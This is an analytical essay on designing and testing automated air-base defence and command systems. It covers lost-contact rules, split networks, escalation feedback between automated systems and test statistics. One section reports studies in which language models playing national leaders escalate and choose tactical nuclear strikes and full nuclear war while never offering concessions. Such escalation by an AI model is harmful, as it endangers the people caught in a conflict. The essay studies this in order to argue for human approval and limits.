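His fire-control headquarters stays largely in one place, in ten shipping containers and seven vehicles. He prefers central control because small units have fewer sensors to compare and might waste scarce missiles. This is reasonable while the headquarters exists, but the launchers need a rule for what to do once it is lost or out of contact.

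### What a cut-off node should do

A node that loses contact could stop. The drifting Navy boats did this in effect, and nobody reported any harm. Stopping is less attractive for a drone in flight, which has to land somewhere, or for an air-defence battery under attack. If an enemy learns that the battery holds fire whenever it loses contact, they can stop it from firing by jamming its links.

The node could instead continue with its last order. This works when the situation changes slowly, but an order becomes more dangerous as it ages. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander travelled there to cancel his orders. Nobody may be able to reach a machine that has lost its links, so its orders need an expiry time and a safe instruction for what to do after that.

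A node can also hold authority granted in advance for a stated area, period and kind of target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 lacked a working link to its headquarters but could still fire, which shows that such authority is both useful and dangerous. Finally, a node could gain new authority because it has lost contact. Each arrangement suits different actions at the base.

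| Action | What a cut-off node may do | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the shelter alarm or turn a sensor | Act as usual | It doesn't |
| Jam a drone | Continue jamming that began before the break | After a few seconds |
| Fire at an object too fast for any airliner | Fire only if the officer authorised it beforehand, and only in the node's own sector | At the time written in the order |
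| Fire at anything else | Hold | No permission given |

The specification also has to state how much silence counts as lost contact. With a limit of two seconds, brief fades in the radio signal would put the node under its isolation rules many times a day. A limit of 60 seconds would use up half of the warning time.

### Mission command and the Perimeter system

Armed forces dealt with lost contact long before computers. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. McGiffin (2024) explains in *Mission (Command) Complete* that American forces delegated authority to lower ranks because commanders and their staffs were too far from the fighting. For example, if a captain has orders to take a bridge so that a convoy can cross, and that bridge has collapsed, the captain may choose another without asking.

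McGiffin argues that mission command will need to change because AI and better networks can give a distant commander enough information to decide quickly without delegating. This is true only while the network works. Watling worries that a general who can see every unit may start directing them, even moving a reconnaissance unit without its commander's knowledge. Officers who get used to this will have little practice at deciding alone when the link fails.

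Watling notes that under mission command, cut-off commanders with partial information may reach conflicting conclusions. Czarnecki and Chamberlain call mission command necessary but insufficient for graceful degradation. It is even harder to apply to software. The captain can work out why the convoy matters, but a software node can be relied on only in conditions that its designers wrote down and tested. For a launcher, mission command therefore means narrow authority granted in advance.

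The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. Lost contact was one of the conditions for the system to act. It went on duty in 1985. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes how it worked, drawing on the account of Valery Yarynich, an officer who helped develop it.

The Soviet leadership first had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff were lost, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles. According to Yarynich, the Soviet Union considered a version without a crew and rejected it. Some other accounts call Perimeter fully automatic, and outsiders can't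 determine which is right.

A subordinate's authority under mission command doesn't change when the radio fails, whereas the Perimeter crew gained authority when communications failed. Perimeter's arrangement can deter an enemy from trying to win by killing the leaders, but it makes a communications fault look like part of an attack. The American missiles that can accept commands from a plane once their control centres go silent pose a milder form of the same risk.

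Ordinary faults are much more common than destroyed headquarters. If a battery loses contact through faults once a day, and an enemy destroys its headquarters once in 1,000 days, only about one loss of contact in 1,000 would be due to the headquarters being destroyed. Perimeter's other conditions made a mistake much less likely, but they weren't fully independent, since a nuclear explosion could also cut the links to leaders who were still alive. At the air base, lost contact is a good reason to start a generator or sound an alarm, but not to permit firing.

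### Two halves with different orders

A network can also break into two groups that both keep working and follow their instructions correctly, but give conflicting orders. Suppose the base has four nodes and six launchers, and an explosion cuts the cables between the north and south sides, leaving each with two nodes and three launchers. A friendly aircraft with a broken identification transmitter radios the south side that it is coming home, so the south side orders everyone to hold. The north side never receives the message, detects an unidentified object approaching fast, and orders a launch.

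The two sides could also waste an interceptor by firing at the same missile, or either side could replace a commander who is still alive on the other. Engineers call this a split-brain failure. It happens because a node can't tell whether the nodes it no longer hears are destroyed or out of reach. Baran's count misses this problem because it treats every group except the largest as ineffective, even though a small group with working launchers can still fire.

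In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that no design lets a split network both answer every request and guarantee that all its answers reflect the same up-to-date record. For the base, this means that one side must sometimes refuse to act, or both must accept the risk of conflicting orders.

The usual solution is to let a group give orders only if it contains more than half of the original nodes, with silent nodes still counted in the total. Two separate groups can't both have a majority. This rule changes the earlier calculation of how many nodes the base needs. Four nodes with a two-vote rule met the limits for availability and wrong actions, but after a two-two split both sides could order a launch. Requiring three votes would prevent this, but it would reduce availability from 99.6 to 94.8 percent, and neither side could fire after a two-two split.

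With five nodes and a three-vote rule, the base can act 99.1 percent of the time. If all five nodes are working, any split into two groups leaves exactly one side with enough votes. The fifth node should be somewhere that a single explosion is unlikely to separate from both sides. Launchers on the side without enough votes follow the rules for cut-off nodes, so each may still fire, within its own sector, at objects that no one could mistake for an airliner.

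The side that keeps control must also know when the other has stopped giving orders. One way is to make authority expire unless it is renewed. If the group in charge has to renew its permission every 10 seconds, a new group can take over after waiting 11 seconds, which leaves one second for differences between clocks. This uses 11 of the officer's 25 spare seconds. Each change of control also gets a higher number, and launchers reject any order numbered lower than the last one they accepted. An old order stuck in a damaged radio then has no effect when the link comes back.

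## Preventing runaway escalation between automated systems

A country can end up in a war it did not choose even if its command system's nodes agree, its communication links work and its old orders expire on time. The opponent's system reacts to everything the country's system does, and the country's designers control only one side of that exchange.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, such as launching a missile because of a fault. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses a line the opponent cares about. There is no known case of an accidental war, but both kinds of escalation have occurred in crises and in wars already under way. Voting and redundancy help against accidental escalation, but inadvertent escalation can happen without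 any fault.

### Two systems that answer each other

Suppose the air base's country and a neighbour each have an automated system that returns fire across the border. Both follow the same sensible rule of answering in kind every 10 seconds. But each side's sensors overcount incoming rockets by about 10 percent, so each reply is 1.1 times as large as the other side's last attack.

If the first salvo has 10 rockets, the salvo after eight exchanges, or 80 seconds, has 21. After 25 exchanges, or a little over four minutes, it has 108. After n exchanges, the force is the starting force multiplied by gⁿ, where g is the multiplier for each reply.

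| Each reply, compared with the other side's last action | Force after 8 exchanges (80 seconds) | Force after 25 exchanges (250 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4.3 times the start | 95 times |
| 1.1 times | 2.1 times | 10.8 times |
| Equal | No change | No change |
| 0.9 times | 0.43 times | 0.07 times |

Each side's log would show a proportionate response to what its sensors reported, and a tester who examined either system alone would pass it. A first action with a tenth of the force would lead to the same result about four minutes later, so even a stray shot or a false warning can start the escalation.

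If the two sides have different multipliers, whether the fighting escalates depends on the product of the two. A side with a multiplier of 1.3 will escalate against a copy of itself, but against an opponent with a multiplier of 0.7 the fighting dies away, because 1.3 × 0.7 is 0.91, which is less than 1.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as part of its input. It cites Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who described arms races with similar equations. His equations also included the cost of arming, which slows a race. Empty launchers and leaders who intervene can also slow real fighting, so the simple model predicts particular battles poorly. It is still useful for showing which changes to a system would help.

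Adding copies of either system would not prevent runaway escalation. If three nodes vote on each reply, all three count the same rockets with the same error and arrive at the same figure of 1.1. Redundancy can even make a runaway more likely, because a missed reply would break the loop and redundancy makes missed replies rarer. Suppose each reply has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, as it might with a single node. The chance of 25 replies in a row is 7 percent. It rises to 49 percent with the two-of-three rule, which lets a side act 97.2 percent of the time, and to 98 percent if any one of the three nodes may act. These figures are only illustrative, because real outages last longer than 10 seconds, but a more dependable system does keep a bad exchange going longer.

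### What a forced pause changes

If an outside authority stopped both sides for 60 seconds after the eighth exchange and nothing else changed, the force would resume at 2.1 times its starting level. It would pass ten times the starting level after 310 seconds instead of 250.

The pause helps only if officers use the minute, for example to discover that the first salvo was a mistake or to change the rule for replies. If both sides cut their multiplier to 0.9, the force would fall below its starting level eight exchanges later. If only one side did, the combined multiplier would be 0.99, and the fighting would continue at almost the same level for a long time.

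Slowing every reply has a similar effect. At one exchange every 10 minutes, the force would still double after eight exchanges, but they would take 80 minutes, long enough for a government to meet and telephone the other side.

### The stock-market crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The crash is a well-documented case of automated systems driving each other to a result that nobody wanted, and it included a forced pause in trading.

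At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began selling E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the shares of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts for the first nine minutes, then sold them aggressively. Their selling increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, with few other buyers, the firms mostly traded the contracts among themselves. The fund's program used volume to measure how much it could sell, but much of that volume came from other programs that were quickly reselling the contracts.

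FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Duffy (2010), the head of the company that runs the Chicago exchange where they traded, told the Senate that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. He said the gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually a quarter of a point, briefly reached 6.5 points, and that at 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.

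Prices steadied when trading resumed, according to the official report quoted by Drum (2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had given traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but slides from regulators at the SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting with the pause.

The pause did not affect the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. Prices recovered because enough buyers thought they were too low. The pause also did not cover the rest of the market, where shares in individual companies went through a separate crisis from about 2:45 and some sold for a penny. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

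The official report found no market manipulation. But in 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing orders he meant to cancel, and American regulators said his orders had contributed to that day's imbalance. How much they contributed is disputed. The case suggests that an outsider who understands two automated military systems may be able to set them against each other.

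*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the 2010 flash crash to explain a "flash war", in which automated attacks and counter-attacks escalate too fast for people to intervene. It notes that the market soon recovered, while the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. Two armies also have no equivalent of an exchange, which receives every order and can halt all traders at once under rules they accepted in order to trade there. If one army stops firing for five seconds, the other may use the pause to attack. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades after the crash, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

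### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame that explored how autonomous systems might affect military crises. Human players directed forces that included these systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might put bombers on alert. This is risky. A commander who hands more decisions to software may look more determined because they have given up some control, but they are also less able to stop if the opponent backs down. The opponent may also miss the signal, since a software setting is much harder to see than bombers with their engines running.

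The study concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. For example, an opponent might turn its ships around to show that it wants to stop, but software trained to predict attacks could classify the turn as a move to a better firing position.

A commentary from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, noted that planners will now have to consider people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other. RAND described its report as exploratory. One game can show that fast systems may cause unintended escalation, but not how often they would.

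### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can repeat a wargame many times if language models play all the parts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model play eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one 10 times in each of three scenarios.

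All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. In some runs, the researchers' escalation score rose unpredictably by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear attacks were rare. They made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time.

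*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people playing the same game, which most such studies do not do. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three GPT models simulated teams of players. The models matched the experts' choices on between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions, depending on the model. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two were also more likely to use an AI weapon for targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

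These models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, by having them play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each side announced an intention, then secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

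In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
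| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference, but a separate experiment found a similar pattern. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65 percent of ordinary games between models ended in war, but every game did when the models knew it would last exactly 10 rounds.

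Payne's rules also made both sides' actions more forceful. To represent accidents, the simulation gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of being replaced with a more forceful one. These accidents occurred in 86 percent of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistook them for the models' own choices. More importantly, the side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory. A player could therefore win by doing slightly more than it expected its opponent to do, which is the 1.1 rule in another form.

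### How much the simulations prove

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game between AI players acting as two nuclear-armed neighbours. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. It could come from the model, its instructions, the rules or the software that runs the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns particularly of escalation by the adjudicator, the player or program that decides what each action leads to. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as adjudicator in every run, and it was also one of their most escalation-prone players.

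Some scenarios are so artificial that restraint is a mistake. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country in a scenario where the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and where launching guaranteed victory. The launch rates, close to 100 percent for several models, are therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave in a crisis where the other side can strike back.

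In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch recommendations varied widely with the prompt's wording. When it was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent.

A model can give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and nearly all of those choices were threats. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. This inconsistency makes it hard to call any model aggressive or peaceful, and it is a reason not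 to rely on one in a crisis, when nobody will have time to ask the same question five times.

A model playing a president lacks the staffs, lawyers, allies and rival ministries that can slow a real government's decisions. Asking it to imagine them may not help, since Lamparth and colleagues found that the discussions their models invented had a "farcical harmony".

People escalate in wargames too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that included senior officials, limited nuclear strikes grew into a full exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that people would have done better. There is also some evidence of restraint by models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crises. The models' choices were close to the human ones at first and diverged in later rounds,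 but the models justified their actions mainly in terms of stability and cooperation.

The rates of nuclear use are therefore poor predictions, but the finding that a model's restraint in one setting may disappear in another seems likely to last. For example, restraint may disappear under a deadline, and the air base's system always works under one.

### Can better information calm a crisis?

Supporters of automation argue that it could make escalation less likely, partly because software does not get tired or frightened. People panic when they are uncertain and short of time, but a commander who can quickly establish that no missile is coming has no reason to act on the worst case. In 1979 and 1980, duty officers recognised false warnings because they could see good data within minutes.

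In the simple model, better data would stop the escalation but not reverse it. Without the 10 percent overcount, both sides would answer at exactly the same level, so the force would stay constant. With the overcount, faster replies would make the force double sooner, in 40 seconds if both sides replied every 5 seconds instead of every 10.

Good information can also frighten the other side. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND worried that better intelligence analysis could convince a country that its nuclear forces were vulnerable. Knowing whether a missile is in the air can calm both sides, but a country that learns where its opponent hides its launchers may feel safer while giving that opponent a reason to fire early or, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests, to automate its own retaliation.

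Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that a single technology usually makes a failure of deterrence possible without being its main cause. Fast software is therefore unlikely to start a war between countries that have no existing dispute. The study found that the danger is greatest when several technologies together worsen older problems.

A designer can use better information to give people more time for review instead of making the system reply faster. If the base cut its classification time from 20 seconds to 10, the duty officer would have 65 seconds instead of 55, enough for two 30-second reviews instead of one.

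### Limits on what the system may do alone

The most direct way to limit escalation is to cap force. Suppose the base's country never lets its system respond with more than twice the force of the first attack. If the opponent always responds with 1.1 times the force used against it, its attacks level off at 2.2 times the force of the first attack, so one side's cap stops the growth on both sides. But this works only if the opponent just reacts to each attack. An opponent that plans to win can find the cap and exceed it.

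The risk of a cap depends on what it covers. If the base could fire only eight interceptors automatically and 12 missiles arrived together, four would need approval. A single officer has time to review one, so three would arrive unopposed. It makes more sense to apply the strictest cap to strikes on the other country. An interceptor that destroys a missile over the base does no damage across the border, so it gives the opponent less reason to retaliate.

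The same reasoning supports a limit on area. The system could fire by itself at objects approaching the base but never at launchers in the neighbouring country. The drawback is that an opponent without this limit can keep launching from safety until the base runs out of interceptors. If the base has 24 interceptors and the opponent sends 30 cheap drones, at least six drones will get past the interceptors even if every one hits. The base would also need guns or jammers, or an officer with the authority to order a strike on the launchers.

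A country can also impose a pause on itself by making authority to act without approval expire. Designers have to match the time limit to the speed of the exchange. If the two sides exchange attacks every ten seconds and each exchange multiplies the force by 1.1, a ten-minute limit would let the force grow about 300-fold. To keep the force below double, authority to strike across the border would have to expire after 70 seconds. An opponent without a limit could time its heaviest attack for the moment of expiry. Authority to launch interceptors therefore needs to last longer than authority to strike, and an officer should be able to renew it early. But if officers renew it by pressing the same key every minute, they will soon do it without thinking.

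The last limit is to require human approval before crossing a threshold. Reasonable thresholds include the first shot across the border, the first attack on a crewed ship and the first strike near nuclear forces, because an opponent is likely to see each as a change in the kind of war. During a 30-second review, the side that waits misses three exchanges, and an opponent that doesn't wait can keep attacking. Some launchers will also have moved before the officer decides. This delay does real military harm, but usually less than delaying an interceptor would.

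The specification should define these thresholds in plain terms and not leave them to a language model. Payne's models treated tactical nuclear weapons as a manageable step and became much more cautious only near total war, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon of any size in war since 1945. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) recommends building escalation thresholds into the software and keeping a person in the loop for decisions that commit a country to a course. Because she is arguing for faster command, her support for these limits is more persuasive, but she offers no test of them.

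A country could also answer with less force than it receives. If the opponent replies with 1.1 times the force it receives and the country replies with 0.8 times, the combined multiplier is 0.88, and the fighting falls to less than half its starting level in about two minutes. If the opponent struck first, the country would receive a quarter more force overall than it delivered. Some governments would accept that to stop a border clash. Against an opponent that intends to invade, the same restraint would mean greater losses.

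### Hotlines and agreements between states

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a hotline the following year. But even an immediate call takes a few minutes, and in that time the force in the simple model would grow tenfold. A hotline therefore helps against automated escalation only if the systems also have limits that contain the fighting while people talk.

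A hotline also requires the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Communication still seems worth having. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, letting the players communicate reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 percent. The players were language models, so this is weak evidence about governments. The main drawback of a hotline is that an opponent can use it to stall or mislead while its forces keep moving.

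Agreements are easier to check when they cover visible behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks. A captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules. A similar agreement might keep uncrewed aircraft a set distance from a border, or require notice before a large exercise with autonomous systems. Complying would mean giving up some surveillance, and a country that cheated would gain a few minutes of surprise.

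Promises about software are much harder to check. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An inspector can't confirm this by looking at a missile, and a technician could change the software's settings after the inspector left. The promise also doesn't cover conventional fighting, where a runaway exchange would probably begin. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If that is right, a country should choose limits it could accept even if the other side ignored them.

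Automation can also make a war harder to end. The Washington research institute CNAS (2021) warned that once combat moves faster than people can follow, they might lose control of escalation and find it much harder to stop fighting. A ceasefire signed at noon has to reach every node and launcher, including those with jammed radios. If each launcher's authority to fire expires at 12:05 unless someone renews it, launchers that never receive the ceasefire order will still stop firing. Without such an expiry, a machine that nobody can reach may keep firing at the other side that afternoon, and officers there will have to work out whether the ceasefire has failed.

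## Testing whether the system is fit for use

An order that expires at 12:05 prevents a late launch only if the launcher's clock is right. The base's other protections depend on similar assumptions, which testers have to check before the system controls a real interceptor. They should start with single parts on a bench and finish with real use under tight limits, because faults are cheaper to find and safer to cause in early tests.

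### From single parts to limited use

| Stage | What testers do at the base | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Test each sensor, node, radio and vote counter alone | A node takes 46 seconds to classify an object instead of 20, or a vote counter gets one of its 27 possible inputs wrong |
| Simulation | Run the whole decision chain on recorded and invented raids | The system recommends firing at an airliner, or its recommendation reaches the officer after second 50 |
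| Removal | Switch off nodes and cut links during a simulated raid | One loss stops the system, recovery takes more than 25 seconds, or a frozen screen still looks live |
| Deception | Let an opposing team try to cause a wrong or missed action | The team succeeds and the crew doesn't notice |
| Field exercise | Use the real equipment outdoors with ordinary crews | Equipment overheats, or the crew goes back to paper |
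| Limited use | Connect the system to live sensors, and later to one launcher | The officer approves everything, or nobody can explain why the system disagreed with her |
| Retesting | Repeat the earlier stages after each software or model change | The new version mishandles a case that the old one got right |

Testers run most trials in simulation, but a simulator includes only what its designers thought of. One built before 1960, for example, would probably not have included radar echoes from the moon. Testers can compare a simulator's output with a week of recorded radar data, and should distrust the simulator if its output is much cleaner than the real data.

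The removal tests can be thorough because the base has only 18 parts, made up of three sensors, three nodes and twelve links. Removing each part alone takes 18 runs, and removing every pair takes another 153. At two minutes a run, that is less than six hours. Removing every combination of three parts would take another 816 runs, or about 27 hours. Testers should also switch the parts back on, since a node that returns with an old picture may do more harm than one that stays off.

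The opposing team has to be free to choose its own methods and timing. If the organisers tell the crew when the false signals will start, the exercise is a demonstration rather than a test. The supplier's engineers should stay away from the consoles during the field exercise, because otherwise the result will partly measure how quickly they can fix faults.

Limited use can begin with the launchers disconnected. The system tracks real air traffic and records what it would have done, while people defend the base as before. If 40 aircraft pass each day, it will have assessed 3,000 in 75 days without endangering any of them. It can then control one launcher in one sector for a few hours at a time.

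### How many trials are enough

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons but doesn't set a number of trials. Suppose a base requires its system to take fewer than 1 wrong action per 1,000 decisions. A thousand trials without a wrong action would not be enough to show that the system meets this limit, because one that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions on average would still have a 37 percent chance of passing them all (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37).

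To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.1 percent, the test must be long enough that a system with that rate would complete it without an error at most 5 percent of the time. The number of trials, n, must therefore satisfy 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 2,995 trials. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation. For the 0.03 percent rate calculated for two-of-three voting, this is about 10,000 trials.

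A good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If the base's true rate of wrong actions is 0.03 percent, less than a third of the limit of 1 in 1,000, the base still has a 59 percent chance of at least one wrong action in 3,000 trials. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer.

| Wrong actions allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.03% |
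|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 41% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 58% |
| 3 | About 7,800 | 79% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one error and then extend the test to 4,700, a bad system gets a second chance to pass, and their confidence falls from 95 to about 92 percent.

If a tenth of the nodes' faults are shared, the two-of-three rate rises to 0.12 percent, and the system would have about a 97 percent chance of failing the 3,000-trial test. The test can therefore reveal a supplier's wrong assumption that the nodes fail independently.

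Failures to respond to attacks need separate trials from wrongful firings, because a simulated attack can't test whether the system would fire at a harmless object. A looser limit on the miss rate requires fewer trials. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than 5 percent of attacks takes 59 simulated attacks without a miss.

At 120 seconds each, 3,000 trials last 100 hours. Software can run them faster than real time, but an officer can't. A crew that manages 30 a day would need 100 days, so most trials will have to run without people. The evidence about the crew will then be weaker. For example, 300 crewed trials without a wrong action show only that the rate of wrong actions is below about 1 percent.

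The trials also have to be independent. Ordinary software that receives the same raid 3,000 times will give the same answer each time, so the testers learn no more than they would from one run. Suppose they write 30 scenarios and run 100 slight variations of each. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of variations per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a scenario. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and a record with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.1 percent.

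### Why battle breaks the assumptions

These calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the decisions the system will face later. In battle, the enemy chooses the situations the system must respond to, so a flaw that appears once in 10,000 random trials can appear in every raid once an enemy has found it.

Suppose 1 percent of the 3,000 trials, or 30, included jamming. If none of those 30 produced a wrong action, they show only that the wrong-action rate under jamming is below about 9.5 percent. If the enemy jams every raid, the base should plan around that figure, not the 0.1 percent limit from the whole test. Testers should therefore report results for each condition separately. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of six conditions takes about 18,000 trials.

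Battle also causes several faults at once. A nearby explosion can damage a radio, cut the power and injure the technician who would have repaired both. The crew may be exhausted or, like the crew of USS Vincennes, expecting an attack. The mix of objects the system detects can also differ from the mix in the tests, as it did for the Patriot in Iraq.

A test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If the supplier updates the system every month, running 3,000 new trials for each update would take 36,000 trials a year. Replaying old cases is an easier way to check whether an update has broken something, but developers learn what those cases are and may tune the software to pass them, so testers also need cases the supplier has never seen. If the system uses a language model, they have to run each case several times because its answer can vary.

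### The four layers of Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the best public example of a large command system undergoing tests like these. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one shared set of data. Soldiers still decide when to fire, so NGC2 is mainly software that combines data and recommends actions, along with the radios and computers it needs. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers of the system and reports how much the Army requested for each in fiscal year 2026. The last column gives an example of a failure that testers could look for.

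| Layer | What it does | Request for 2026 | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives soldiers the tools and maps they use | $215 million | A map leaves out data the user needs |
| Data | Supplies all the applications from a common source | $140 million | One wrong position appears in every application |
| Infrastructure | Provides computing and storage, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million | Computers overheat |
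| Transport | Moves information by radio, satellite and other links | $1,742 million | A link drops behind a ridge |

The data layer is probably the most dangerous place for a fault, because every application draws on it. During the Army's trials, the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested a prototype from a team led by Anduril, while the 25th Infantry Division tested one from Lockheed Martin on older hardware. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to carry data across the force, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A common layer makes it easier for divisions to share information, but a faulty update could now affect all of them.

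### The exercises from August 2025 to July 2026

The Army planned monthly exercises called Ivy Sting for the 4th Division from August 2025 to March 2026. It held five, the first in September according to The Washington Times (2025). Anduril wrote that month that soldiers had fired 26 live howitzer missions with its artillery software and were much faster than crews using the old system. Even if all 26 missions succeeded, that would only show that the failure rate is below about 11 percent.

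Ivy Sting 3, in December, was harder. Howitzer crews on the move were supposed to receive their missions from division headquarters through NGC2. The guns fired, but the artillery software couldn't handle some of the missions. The division met 11 of its 13 main objectives. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the software was "not quite ready" and that the code had not been due until January. The exercise, held in Colorado, was a good way to find this out. The reporter also saw a unit's supply status written on a piece of cardboard from a ration pack, where no data layer could share it.

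The Army Test and Evaluation Command then evaluated an Ivy Sting held in January and February 2026 and reported progress in all four layers. According to GAO, it wrote that the links in the transport layer had been "resilient and effective", but that the exercise had not stressed that layer to its fullest capacity. Baran's simulations are a reason not to assume that the links would hold under heavier attack. The evaluators left a study of the system's vulnerabilities for later events, along with tests of how the data layer and the cloud work together over degraded links.

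By April the Army had run a small test of this kind. It cut a rocket artillery company off from the rest of the formation and told the company to carry out a fire mission with the data it had. Tom Keane, an Anduril executive, told The Washington Times (2026) that the launchers could still share data with each other. That is encouraging, but it is a supplier's account of one test. An assessor would want to know how long the company was cut off, how old its data became, and whether it received conflicting orders when the link returned.

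In May, the Ivy Mass exercise put most of the division in the field against a live opponent. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), an article from the Army office that runs the programme, reported that a red team attacked the units with electronic warfare and cyberattacks. Ellis's armoured vehicle served as the main hub, and its computers could run applications for other vehicles when outside links failed. Testers should see what happens to those vehicles when the hub is lost. The article listed faster decisions and better availability among the exercise's goals, but gave no results for the red team's attacks.

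### "Ready to scale"

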